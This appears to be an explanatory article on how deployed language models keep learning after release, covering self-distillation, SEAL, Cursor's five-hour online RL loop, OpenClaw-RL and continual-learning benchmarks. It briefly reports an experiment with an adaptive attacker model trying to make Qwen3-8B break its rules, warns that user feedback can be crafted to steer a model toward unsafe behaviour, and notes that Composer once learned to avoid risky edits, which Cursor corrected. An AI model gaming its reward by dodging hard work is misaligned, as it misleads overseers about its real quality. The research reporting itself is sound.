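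1. The deployed model works on the user's side and sends records of its attempts to the server.
2. On the server, the model reads these records one at a time and adds general lessons to a list.
3. The server takes further records and cuts each one off just before one of the model's actions. The student writes the next action, and self-distillation moves it towards a frozen teacher with the lessons in its context.
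4. The updated model returns to the user's side, and the cycle starts again.

The student writes only one action at a time, starting from a recorded situation, so the server never has to run the user's software. The method needs no numerical reward because the student learns from text, such as a report that a move hit a wall.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on two small grid games whose rules the model had to discover. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a three-by-three grid with two holes. Qwen3-1.7B won 7.3% of games at first, 23.8% with its own lessons in the context and 31.1% after training on them. Training could improve on having the lessons in the context because it covered many game positions beyond those the lessons came from. Lessons written by the larger Qwen3-4B helped the small model less, giving 22.7% after training, perhaps because they described strategies the small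 model could not carry out.

Extracting lessons first was essential. In Sokoban, where the player pushes a box to a target, Qwen3-4B won 7.5% of games before training, 7.8% after self-distillation from raw records, and 21.4% after self-distillation with extracted lessons. Qwen3-1.7B's instruction-following score, used to check for forgetting, stayed close to the original during the Frozen Lake training, whereas training on teacher-written answers caused a clear decline.

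*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) hides the whole process behind an ordinary chat interface. An application sends requests to the model as usual, and the system saves each exchange with a score in a buffer. Meanwhile, a second GPU trains a LoRA adapter on random samples from the buffer and loads the updated adapter into the running model. Each example can stay in the buffer for 50 updates, so the system can learn more from it.

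In one experiment, Qwen3-8B had to obey several rules in each of 100 scenarios while another model tried to make it break one. The attacker adapted after each failed attempt. A program checked every response, and the teacher's hint included the result. If the response failed the check, the hint also explained that the user's message had been an attack.

| Method | Rules kept at the end | Rules kept in scenarios not yet met | Forgetting |
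|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 27.2% | – | – |
| Past feedback in the context | 24.1% | 28.3% | 8.9 points |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 49.0% | 37.6% | 5.4 points |
| Self-distillation | 75.2% | 61.2% | 4.2 points |

Forgetting here is the average drop from the model's best score on a group of scenarios to its final score on them. It covers only these attacks, so it does not measure any loss of unrelated abilities. The 75.2% comes from scenarios the model had trained on, so 61.2% is the better measure of how well the lesson transferred. The comparison is not strong evidence against notes, because the model without weight updates had up to 20,000 tokens of raw feedback in its context, and Dong and colleagues found raw records much less useful than extracted lessons.

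### SEAL: writing its own training text

A model can also write new text about an experience and train on that, instead of matching a teacher's probabilities. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called SEAL that does this, and calls the text a self-edit. For a passage of facts, a self-edit is a list of the passage's implications. For an ARC puzzle, it is a set of instructions that specifies the step size, the number of passes through the data and how to alter the example grids.

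SEAL trains a model to write useful self-edits through two nested loops. The inner loop trains a LoRA adapter on one self-edit and then tests the adapted model. For facts, the adapted model answers questions about the passage without having the passage in its context. The outer loop compares several self-edits and trains the model to write more like those that led to the best results. Testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds because each requires its own training run.

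Training Qwen2.5-7B directly on a passage barely helped, raising accuracy from 32.7% to 33.5%. Adding implications written by the base model raised it to 39.7%. SEAL's self-edits reached 47.0%, slightly more than implications from the much stronger GPT-4.1 (46.3%). When the model learned 200 passages together, SEAL reached 43.8%. On ARC, the outer loop raised the success rate of Llama-3.2-1B's self-edits from 20% to 72.5%. That test had only eight puzzles, all chosen because a model of this size could solve them with the right training settings, and human-designed settings solved all eight.

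SEAL has no protection against forgetting. When Zweiger and colleagues trained it on a series of passages, one at a time, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined but never collapsed.

The outer loop also needs questions with known answers, which the researchers had for every training passage. It uses them to penalise self-edits that mislead the model. After release, a model would write self-edits about new material that nobody has prepared questions for. If a self-edit contained a false implication, the inner loop would still train the model on it.

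### When the teacher is wrong

Self-distillation has a similar weakness, because its loss measures only agreement with the teacher, and the teacher is the model itself. Suppose a manager writes "ignore the tax line" about one tax-exempt invoice, and the model applies this to everything from that supplier. With the message in its context, the teacher assigns a 90% probability to skipping the tax check on the supplier's other invoices. The student learns to match that probability, so the loss falls to zero even though the student is wrong 90% of the time. The misreading would have ended with the session if it had stayed in the context, and someone could have deleted it from a note, but in the weights it affects every later session.

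Li and colleagues had a separate, stronger model review 500 points from real users that SLIFT had labelled as Fixes. The reviewer agreed with 422 of the labels, judged 44 points to be optional and 22 to be unsuitable for training, and was unsure about the other 12. If the reviewer was right, SLIFT would have misread about 13% of these points and made them default behaviour, even though it is designed to limit each lesson. The researchers also found that users' first follow-ups gave clear, specific and usable feedback in 50% of real conversations, compared with 97% of simulated ones, so tests with simulated users make learning from feedback look easier than it is.

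Some follow-ups are deliberately misleading. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't by itself distinguish a harmless correction from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

The student can also pick up habits that make sense only with the hint. Shenfeld and colleagues found that some SDFT models began answers with "Based on the text" when there was no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss stopped this, but they consider it a makeshift fix.

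Self-distillation may be least reliable on the problems a model gets wrong, which are where it most needs correction. *Correcting or Continuing?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied the wider family of methods in which a frozen teacher grades the student's own answers. Training only on competition mathematics problems that the student failed lowered accuracy in all eight configurations. With a broader mix of problems, the same procedure raised accuracy by 4.6 points. The paper's explanation is that the teacher judges each token given the student's earlier ones, so it may continue a mistake the student has already made.

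Self-distillation can also fail when the teacher performs well. *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?* (2026) reports that agents often searched better with feedback in their context, but training did not reliably transfer the improvement to the weights. The agents fell back on standard patterns of reasoning and searching that had little to do with the question.

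Developers also have to decide how often to update the teacher. With a frozen teacher, SDFT was stable but learned less, because the teacher did not benefit from the student's progress. When the live student served as the teacher, small random changes compounded and training broke down. The slow average avoided both problems in those tests. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) found that a quickly updated average can still copy the student's errors and reinforce them, especially when training covers long chains of reasoning. It recommends freezing the teacher for a while, then replacing it with a newer copy.

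The timing of the replacement matters too. According to *When Should the Teacher Move?* (2026), replacing the teacher at fixed intervals can fail after appearing to work for a long time, because one badly timed update can cause a permanent loss of ability. Short training runs do not reveal the problem. Online Experiential Learning replaces its teacher after a set number of training steps in each round, and its experiments lasted only a few rounds.

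## How does reinforcement learning from live users work?

Self-distillation from conversations needs users who explain what was wrong, but most reactions contain no explanation. A programmer, for example, keeps the model's code, deletes it or asks again. Reinforcement learning can use these reactions because it needs only a score. In online reinforcement learning, the scores come from people using the released model, whereas in the usual post-training that Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they come from a reward model, a separate network that grades answers.

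The coding company Cursor has applied the method to two products. Tab suggests code while a programmer types, and Composer is an agent that edits files and runs commands.

### From an accepted suggestion to a changed weight

Whenever a user types or moves the cursor, Tab predicts their next action and may show it as a suggestion, which they accept by pressing the Tab key. Suppose the developer wants a suggestion to appear only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a reward that does this: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

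0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25%.

The system can't calculate how a user's decision would change if a weight rose slightly, as it can with a prediction error. A policy gradient avoids this problem by changing the probability of the action the model took:

θ ← θ + ηR∇ln π_θ(a|s)

Here s is the situation, a is the action, R is the reward and π_θ(a|s) is the probability the model gave that action. A positive reward makes the action more likely next time and a negative one makes it less likely.

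Suppose a single weight, w, controls whether the model shows one kind of suggestion, with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)). At w = 0 the probability is 50%, and the slope of its logarithm is 0.5. With a step size of 0.4, an accepted suggestion raises w by 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.15, which brings the probability to 53.7%. A rejected one instead lowers w by 0.05, which brings the probability to 48.8%. If the model shows ten suggestions before updating and users accept two, the total change in w is 2 × 0.15 − 8 × 0.05 = −0.1, so the model shows them less often. If users accept four, the total is +0.3 and the model shows them more often. The model learns when to withhold suggestions from these updates, without receiving an estimate of p.

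Cursor's real reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The benefit was fewer interruptions for about the same amount of useful code.

### Why a user's reaction is a poor score

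User feedback is noisy, because people also reject good suggestions when they are distracted or have changed their plans. Suppose users accept one model's suggestions 25% of the time and another's 26%. Telling the two apart with reasonable confidence takes about 15,000 suggestions from each. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor can collect this much feedback quickly, but most businesses can't.

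A live request also gives the system only one attempt to score, which doesn't show whether the model did well or the task was easy. In *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a Sequoia Capital podcast, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the computing company Fireworks explained that a simulation can run 16 or 128 attempts at the same task. Training can then compare each attempt with the group's average. If a success earns 1, a failure earns 0 and 14 of 16 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.875, so each success counts for 0.125 and each failure for −0.875.

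Some feedback arrives too late. A programmer may keep an edit today and find a bug in it next week, by which time a company that updates every five hours could have replaced the model more than 30 times. Feedback is also biased towards what people notice. Slow or badly formatted answers annoy them at once, while a security hole may go unnoticed for years. People who dislike the model may stop using it, so the training data no longer include their reactions.

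### Cursor's five-hour loop

Despite these problems, live feedback has one large advantage over simulation. Cursor trains Composer mainly in artificial coding environments, and Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, say that it is much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer. Models that imitate users introduce errors of their own, and real users remove that source of error. The account, from March 2026, describes a cycle of five steps:

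1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint, collecting billions of tokens of interactions.
2. Cursor's data systems turn the responses into rewards.
3. The training system calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and applies the changes.
4. The new checkpoint goes through a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to catch any significant loss of ability.
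5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and starts again.

The cycle takes about five hours, so users can receive several new versions in a day. Cursor keeps most details of its rewards private. Part of the reward depends on the edits the model makes. Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that the company also looks for signs that a user was happy or sad about a response.

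Dzhulgakov called live training "the cherry on top", and Cassano explained that it can't replace the earlier stages because people won't use a bad model and so won't provide feedback. Cursor therefore teaches reasoning and tool use in simulation first, where a strange answer wastes computing time but doesn't harm anyone's work.

### What the three A/B results show

An A/B test gives two versions of a product to different groups of users at the same time. Cursor A/B tested updates to Composer 1.5 on people using Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model, and reported three changes.

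| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the user's code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

These results are reasonable evidence that live training changed the model's behavior with real users in the direction Cursor wanted. A simultaneous comparison rules out some other explanations, such as users becoming more skilled over time. But Cursor tested its own product and chose which measures to publish. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, and don't specify whether the first two changes are relative or in percentage points.

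The results are much weaker evidence that Composer became a better programmer. More edits would survive if the model attempted fewer difficult ones, and Composer did at one stage learn to avoid risky edits, which Cursor corrected. Shorter waits alone could make users complain less. The first two measures are also close to what the training probably rewarded, so they are less independent than a check for bugs a month later would be. The test also did not include a model given the same amount of extra training in simulation, so it isn't evidence that live users were the better source of feedback.

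### Why the data must come from the current model

The policy-gradient formula gives the right average update only if the model version being trained also produced the actions. Suppose Tab's suggestions are too long and users reject many of them. One update makes the suggestions shorter. Training on the same rejections again pushes the model to shorten them further, before users have responded to the new length. Jackson and colleagues give two reasons to avoid such off-policy data: it can cause this over-optimisation, and it makes learning from an already noisy reward harder.

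To get fresh data, Cursor has to deploy each new version to users. In September 2025, deploying a Tab checkpoint and collecting data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. Composer's five-hour cycle keeps its data fully or almost fully on-policy.

In the live loop, Cassano said, training chips spend long periods idle because each update needs a large batch of user responses to the latest version of the model. In simulated training, the chips stay busy because the model can start new attempts while the trainer is still processing old ones, though some attempts then come from slightly outdated weights.

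### Learning from a personal agent's conversations

Cursor can average over a huge number of users, but a personal agent may have only one. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from much less data by taking two kinds of information from whatever follows the agent's action, such as the user's reply or an error message.

A judge model reads the action and what followed, then scores the action +1, −1 or 0 several times, and the majority vote becomes the reward. If the reply contains a usable correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge also rewrites it as a short hint. A reply like "Thanks, looks good" produces no hint. The system then applies self-distillation, using the model with the hint as the teacher. By default, the reward and the hint have equal weight in the training loss. Every scored action provides a reward, while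 hints are rarer but show which tokens should change.

A bad hint can make the teacher assign high probability to tokens that the student would almost never write, which makes training unstable. The system therefore compares several candidate hints. Suppose the student's four most likely next tokens are "The", "First", "Step" and "So". If three of these are in the teacher's top four with one hint and only one is with another, the system chooses the first hint. It either adds up this overlap across the whole response or chooses a hint separately for each token. It also limits the difference between the teacher's and student's log probabilities to between −1 and 1, so the comma after "YES" in the earlier example would count as −1 instead of −2.77.

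As with Cursor's loop, users never wait for training. Separate programs answer requests, judge past actions and update the weights. The system loads new weights only at set points. In the experiments with personal agents, it took a training step after every 16 samples.

Wang and colleagues tested it with three simulated users. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. None stated their preference in the first message of a session. The researchers counted how many sessions passed before the model's first response met the preference in three sessions in a row.

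| Method | Sessions needed, one model shared by all three | Sessions needed, separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Rewards only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (saved memories) | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Combining the two signals clearly worked better than using either one alone. In a test with a larger model, picking hints at random raised the average number of sessions needed from about 12.5 to 16.1, slightly worse than using rewards only. However, for a single user, changing the weights was no faster on average than saving memories, and for the student it was slower (19.2 sessions against 13.4).

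The advantage appeared when the three users shared a model. Wang and colleagues suspect that learning one preference helped with the others. The shared model also trained on all three users' conversations, so the extra data may have helped. Real users' preferences could conflict, and few users would be as easy to satisfy as this teaching assistant, who accepted any grading response of at least 100 tokens.

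### Longer tasks bring fewer but clearer verdicts

In March 2026, Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for hours before returning to the user. A programmer who now judges 60 small edits a day might then judge one finished feature. The system would get one reward instead of 60, but that reward would be more meaningful, because each edit can look fine even when the feature doesn't work.

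Longer tasks also conflict with rapid updates. If a task takes eight hours, a five-hour cycle ends before anyone can judge the result. Cassano said Cursor was shortening its cycle while it worked out the right training settings, but would have to lengthen it later.

A single verdict also doesn't show which of hundreds of actions caused a failure, a problem called credit assignment. OpenClaw-RL addresses it by adding the judge's score for each step to the reward for the final result. This raised the final score from 0.19 to 0.25 for agents trained to use software tools, and from 0.31 to 0.33 for agents that operate a computer through its screen.

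Cursor used a related method to train a later model, Composer 2.5. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, gives the example of an agent that calls a nonexistent tool, gets an error and then makes hundreds of valid calls. The mistake hardly affects the final reward, so during training Cursor inserts a list of the available tools just before the mistake and uses self-distillation to correct that one turn. Composer 2.5 also trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. Both changes concern training before release, and the announcement doesn't mention live reinforcement learning.

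### Who updates released models this way?

Companies can also learn from users without changing a released model's weights. Suppose a programmer tells an assistant on Monday that her team has stopped using a software library. A memory feature can save this as a note, while periodic retraining may include the conversation in the training data for a model released months later. With a loop like Cursor's, her reaction could contribute to an update that reaches all users by Monday evening. But it would be one of a great many reactions, so the updated model still wouldn't have learned that her team dropped the library.

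Online reinforcement learning differs from periodic retraining partly in speed, because Composer's weights also stay fixed between updates. Cursor's loop is distinct because each update starts from the version in use and trains it on how people responded to that version.

Cursor is a documented case of this practice, but it is unclear whether it still does this. In July 2026 it released Grok 4.5, which it trained jointly with SpaceXAI on data that included trillions of tokens from Cursor's users. In this case, the user data went into retraining for a new release. Handy AI's *Model Drop*, a commentary on the launch, concluded that the Composer line appeared to be dead, at least for now. SpaceX then acquired Cursor in August and renamed it Grok Build, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). Cursor has not been shown to run the five-hour loop on Grok models.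 It also offers models from Anthropic and Google, but doesn't control their weights.

Other developers can copy the basic design. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version for code completion. The system updates a model based on which suggestions users accept or reject, then deploys the updated model if an A/B test shows a higher acceptance rate.

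There is less evidence about the largest laboratories. In September 2025, Jackson and colleagues called Cursor's approach unusual and said that most other providers trained on fixed data sets or used paid raters, then released a new model every few months. This description comes from a competitor and is more than a year old, so it doesn't establish what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google do in December 2026. A company could also update a model's weights without announcing it. In February 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic was still working on having a single model learn on the job. This suggests that Anthropic had not yet solved the problem, but he was describing a more ambitious goal than small, frequent updates from user feedback.

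## Which methods do best when compared on the same tests?

Researchers usually introduce a method with tests they chose themselves, so scores from different papers can't be compared directly. SDFT's first tests used chemistry questions, for example, while ACE's used simulated apps. In 2026 several groups built common tests. A fair comparison also has to separate learning during the test from existing ability, because a strong model can score well without learning anything.

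### Separating learning from ability

Suppose one agent scores 80% on both its first ten tasks and its last ten, while another rises from 40% to 60%. The first is more useful, but only the second shows any sign of learning, and it may have improved only because the later tasks were easier.

One remedy is to test a model on every task before training and again after each stage. Here is an invented example with three tasks:

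| Tested after training on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Task 1 | 70 | 42 | 32 |
| Task 2 | 63 | 60 | 35 |
| Task 3 | 55 | 58 | 65 |

Backward transfer measures what later training does to earlier tasks. If there are K tasks and R(i, j) is the score on task j after training on task i, then

backward transfer = 1/(K − 1) × Σ [R(K, k) − R(k, k)], for k = 1 to K − 1

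Task 1 falls from 70 to 55 and task 2 from 60 to 58, so backward transfer is (−15 − 2)/2 = −8.5, where a negative value means forgetting.

Forward transfer measures whether earlier training helps with tasks the model has not trained on yet:

forward transfer = 1/(K − 1) × Σ [R(k − 1, k) − R(0, k)], for k = 2 to K

Earlier training lifts task 2 from 40 to 42 and task 3 from 30 to 35, so forward transfer is (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5.

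A frozen model scores 0 on both measures, so it would look better than this one on forgetting. A comparison therefore also needs to include how much the model improves on each task when trained on it, such as task 1's rise from 50 to 70.

### Eight methods on one small model

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) tested eight methods on the same sequences of tasks. All started from Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-weight model, with its step-by-step reasoning mode turned off.

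- GEPA and ACE leave the weights fixed and carry a prompt or playbook from one stage to the next.
- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on correct answers, and SDFT trains it to match a teacher's probabilities.
- GRPO is reinforcement learning that compares each of eight attempts with the group's average. SDPO, as used here, learns from pairs of better and worse attempts.
- Cartridges trains a small KV cache, 2,048 tokens long, which the system loads ahead of every prompt. In-Place TTT changes some weights while the model reads.

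Two of these differ from the published methods with the same names. In the original SDFT, the teacher has an expert's answer in its context, and its weights slowly follow the student's. In the July study, the teacher is the model from the end of the previous stage. The study describes this as its only modification, so the teacher would still have the expert's answer in its context. But the study also describes the result as a pull towards the model's earlier behaviour.

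The method the study calls SDPO is a form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better of two answers more likely relative to the worse one. The study cites a paper by Hübotter and colleagues, but Shenfeld and colleagues describe that paper as an independent proposal of self-distillation, which is a different method. The study's SDPO results are therefore not evidence about self-distillation.

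The methods also trained on different data. Most used only material from the current stage, while Cartridges and In-Place TTT used material from all stages so far, which amounts to replay.

### New domains: the prompts forgot most

In the first setting, models were trained on tool use, then finance questions, then biology, with 500 examples for each. GEPA's finance score rose by almost 40% during the finance stage, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. ACE showed the same pattern but was slightly more stable. SDFT was the only method to finish with all three scores at or above the untrained model's. The DPO-style method also finished above that level in finance and biology, and both it and SDFT kept tool-use scores at around 55–60%. Scores for Cartridges and In-Place TTT mostly stayed flat or declined.

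The result for prompts is not as bad as it looks. Each domain required its own answer format, and an answer in the wrong format scored zero, so a prompt rewritten for biology could fail at finance even if the model still knew how to do the calculation. A real system could also save the finance prompt and load it again for finance questions. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested this kind of separation by task on a series of code repairs. With everything else held fixed, a useful skill improved or harmed overall performance depending on which kinds of task could retrieve it.

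### Changed facts: when stability becomes a fault

The second setting used facts that changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. At each of three stages, the study tested 50 changed facts and 50 that had stayed the same. An answer counted as correct if its F1 score, a measure of word overlap with the right answer, was at least 0.5. If the right answer is "Buenos Aires", "Buenos Aires Argentina" scores 0.8.

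GEPA did best on the changed facts, scoring 0.18 at the first stage and 0.24 at the third, but its score on the stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. It chose prompts only by their results on changed facts, so prompts that lowered the score on stable facts could still be selected. GRPO averaged 1.6 points above the untrained model on changed facts, with a best gain of 6.2 points, and its performance on stable facts did not fall. SDFT's score on stable facts halved, from about 0.30 to 0.15, and it learned the changed facts poorly. Cartridges averaged 0.8 points below the untrained model on changed facts, and In-Place TTT stayed within a few points of that model.

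The study calls the failure to forget outdated facts "catastrophic memorizing". Suppose a town has a new mayor, and the previous version of the model gives the old mayor's name a probability of 90%. Training that pulls the model towards its previous version protects that answer as well as the facts that are still true, because the pull doesn't depend on which facts have changed. The original SDFT should avoid this problem, because its teacher would have the new mayor's name in its context.

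The evidence is weaker on a cleaner version of the test, which excludes the many Wikipedia edits that only reformat or clarify an entry and gives partial credit for partly correct answers. On this version, SDFT preserved the stable facts but still did not learn the changed ones. Plain supervised fine-tuning did not learn them either, although it has no mechanism for keeping the model close to its old answers. Both methods took only about 16 gradient steps per stage, so too little training may explain the failure just as well as excessive stability.

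GRPO and the DPO-style method both scored about 0.22 on the last set of changed facts in the cleaner test, and the untrained model scored 0.17, a difference of two or three answers out of 50. It is also unclear how much GRPO taught the model, since the method can't reward a new fact that the model never produces. The study lists the 50 tested changes separately from the 500 used in training. If the two sets do not overlap, training on one would not supply the answers to the other, and the test would be a poor measure of whether a method can revise a particular belief.

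### Slow drift and growing chains of actions

In the third setting, the model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether each company's share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. It trained on about 500 reports from each year between 2015 and 2020, in chronological order. The untrained model was right about half the time.

| Method | Result on annual reports |
|---|---|
| SDFT | About 50% on past years; rose to about 62% on future years |
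| Cartridges | 55–58% on both |
| In-Place TTT | 46.9% on average |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Near chance |
| GRPO | Fell on both past and future years |
| GEPA | Fell on future years |
| ACE | Improved on past years but failed on future ones |

GRPO probably did badly because the reward was so noisy. If a share price rises for reasons unrelated to the report, GRPO still rewards whatever reasoning led to the guess "up". The general advice on financial analysis that GEPA added to its prompt did not help with later years.

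SDFT's 62% is weak evidence that it learned a lasting pattern. The reports end in 2020, so the last "future" score appears to cover only one year and 50 reports. If so, SDFT made 31 correct predictions, and coin flips would get at least that many right about 6% of the time.

The fourth setting tested chains of actions in web apps, where each step depends on the earlier ones. In Gmail, for example, the agent creates a label, renames it and then applies it to an email. A chain succeeds only if every step does. The study tried only two methods in this setting. ACE raised the success rate of the larger Qwen3-32B on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Supervised fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's rate from 0 to 40.0% on three-step chains, 20.0% on five-step chains and 6.7% on ten-step chains.

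Both gains have caveats. The researchers built ACE's playbook from 25 to 30 chains and held none out for testing, so the agent may have partly remembered those chains. Qwen3-8B trained on successful attempts by larger models, including 1,360 for the three-step chains, so it learned from those models' experience instead of its own.

### AgentCL: making sure there is something to reuse

A memory can't help if the tasks have nothing in common. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses sequences designed so that later tasks can reuse solutions, evidence or ways of working from earlier ones. For example, a coding sequence might ask for a program that reads dates, and later for a calendar that needs such a program. The benchmark covers coding, research and language reasoning. It measures how much earlier experience improves later results, and compares the designed sequences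 with ordinary ones, which don't guarantee anything reusable.

The designed sequences showed clearer differences in how well agents learned new things than ordinary sequences, which did little to distinguish good memory designs from bad ones. On ordinary sequences and separate held-out tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made agents worse. Shu and colleagues tested only memories stored outside the weights, including one that filters out unreliable experiences before saving them.

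*ContinualSkillBench* gives agents 100 linked tasks in each of five subjects. Working through them in order generally helped, but the gains varied widely between models and subjects, so a memory that works well in one job may do little in another.

### Continual Learning Bench: the same agent with and without its past

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measure learning by running each system twice. One run keeps its experience from task to task, and the other starts every task afresh. The difference in reward is the gain. To compare different kinds of task, they divide it by the room for improvement:

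normalised gain = (r_with − r_without)/(r_max − r_without)

In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon reviews. It has to discover, for example, that "vrf" marks a verified purchase and that prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. A correct answer scores 1 point if the agent used none of its 15 exploratory queries, and less the more it used. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 8.2 points when it started each question afresh and 22.1 when it kept its experience from earlier questions. Its normalised gain is 13.9/(40 − 8.2), or about 44%.

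The six sequences contain 301 tasks in total. Experts checked that each sequence was realistic and had a hidden pattern an agent could learn. For each sequence, the table below shows the system with the highest final reward and gives its result as a share of the maximum.

| What the agent has to learn | Starting afresh | With experience |
|---|---|---|
| Which radio channels exist, including silent ones | 22% | 51% |
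| How two software projects are organised | 53% | 61% |
| How disease survival depends on patients' traits | 31% | 30% |
| How a database is laid out | 21% | 55% |
| How three kinds of poker opponent play | 25% | 30% |
| How furniture sales grow in three cities | 36% | 84% |

Agents gained most from experience on tasks where they could keep a running record, such as a list of channels or several years of sales data. Experience helped much less with inferring an opponent's strategy, and did not help with combining medical studies that had different biases.

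### The latest scores, and their weak spots

A copy of the leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* from 25 November 2026 still lists the 12 systems in the original paper, with some figures revised. It has no results for newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. These are eight of its entries:

| Model | How it keeps experience | Normalised gain | Normalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|
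| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full record in context | 24.1% | 19.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, with summaries when context fills | 24.1% | 18.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 (retrieved memories) | 22.4% | 14.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Full record in context | 19.5% | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Full record in context | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 7.7% | 6.6% |
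| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full record in context | 3.6% | −7.6% |

Normalised reward compares every system with GPT-5.4 starting fresh, which scores 0. A negative reward therefore means that a system did worse with experience than GPT-5.4 did without any.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full record works better than dedicated memory systems. This holds for ACE and for Sonnet's notepad but is doubtful for Mem0. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 had a higher gain than the full record but a lower reward. In the original paper, the two gains were almost equal and had wide margins of error.

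Gain is a noisy measure because the researchers ran most systems five times with experience but only once without it. In the poker sequence, GPT-5.4 without experience won between 64 and 142 big blinds (the standard unit of betting), depending on the software around it. A system that scores poorly without experience can also show a large gain and still perform badly. In the medical sequence, Sonnet with a notepad had the highest gain of all 12 systems but the lowest final reward.

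The researchers also split the gain between the first task after conditions changed and the tasks that followed. Sonnet with a notepad carried the most knowledge across a change, while Claude Code and the systems that kept full records adapted faster afterwards. GPT-5.4 with its full record and ACE carried almost nothing across. These changes are rare (the poker opponent changes only four times in 120 hands), so the first part of the gain is based on few tasks.

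Two failures show that the agents had trouble using earlier information. One sales agent judged its forecast of New York bed sales too high, so it forecast flat sales of about 230 a year instead. After the next score, it switched to a forecast that rose from 321 to 580. It had let one year's feedback override all its information about long-term growth. Another agent was estimating survival for 36 groups of patients. For the 28 groups that the current study couldn't identify, it gave the same estimates each time, although it had notes from earlier studies on the relevant traits.

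*Continual Learning Exam* includes newer models. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code scored highest, at 47.7%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex scored 33.2%. Given feedback and one chance to revise failed work, the 17 systems improved by a median of 5.3 percentage points, though part of that may come just from having a second try. The benchmark doesn't measure how much saved experience helps, since no system did the same assignments without it.

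### How well the benchmarks match human adaptation

Of the three main benchmarks, Continual Learning Bench best tests learning from few examples, because a single query can reveal a fact that helps with many later questions. The July study uses 500 training examples per stage, which is much less like a manager explaining a mistake once. The July study's backward transfer is the clearest measure of retention. Continual Learning Bench also tests retention by bringing back earlier poker opponents, but only within one run.

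AgentCL tests most directly whether an agent can apply lessons to new cases, because its designers control what later tasks can reuse. This makes it less suited to testing whether an agent drops old beliefs. The Wikipedia test is small and its data are uncertain, but it measures revision most directly because it checks that unchanged facts are retained. The database sequence is closer to ordinary work. After question 20, it adds a new price column and leaves the old one in place, so the agent has to notice that its earlier method still runs but gives outdated prices.

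None of the three has human scores yet, so a 24% gain can't be expressed as a fraction of what a person would learn. Snorkel AI says it is working on human baselines for some of the tasks.

### What an 8B model leaves open

The July study warns that its results are not a definitive ranking and that the methods may compare differently on larger models or with reasoning switched on. Its Gmail test suggests that model size could matter. Before any learning, Qwen3-8B never completed a three-step chain, so it had no successes of its own to learn from, while Qwen3-32B completed about a third of them.

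Model size also affects self-distillation. The original SDFT beat supervised fine-tuning on chemistry questions only with the larger models tested. The effectiveness of prompts and playbooks depends on how well a model writes and follows advice, so GEPA's forgetting on Qwen3-8B may not be typical of a leading model.

Continual Learning Bench can't show whether notes or weight updates work better, because none of the 12 systems it tests changes its weights. Outside researchers also can't freely retrain the commercial models on its leaderboard. A direct comparison would need a large open-weight model that can do the benchmark's tasks, tested once with notes and once with weight updates from the same experience.

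## What does it cost to keep a model learning?

A fair comparison of notes and weight updates should also include their costs. The four main costs are computing an update, storing the versions that updates create, running those versions for users, and getting feedback worth learning from. Cheaper chips reduce the first three, but the supply of feedback depends mostly on people.

### Computing an update

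Bansal and colleagues estimate that one gradient step on all of a model's weights, over a context of T tokens, takes about as much computation as generating 1.2 × T tokens. For a 100,000-token text, one step takes about as much computation as generating 120,000 tokens.

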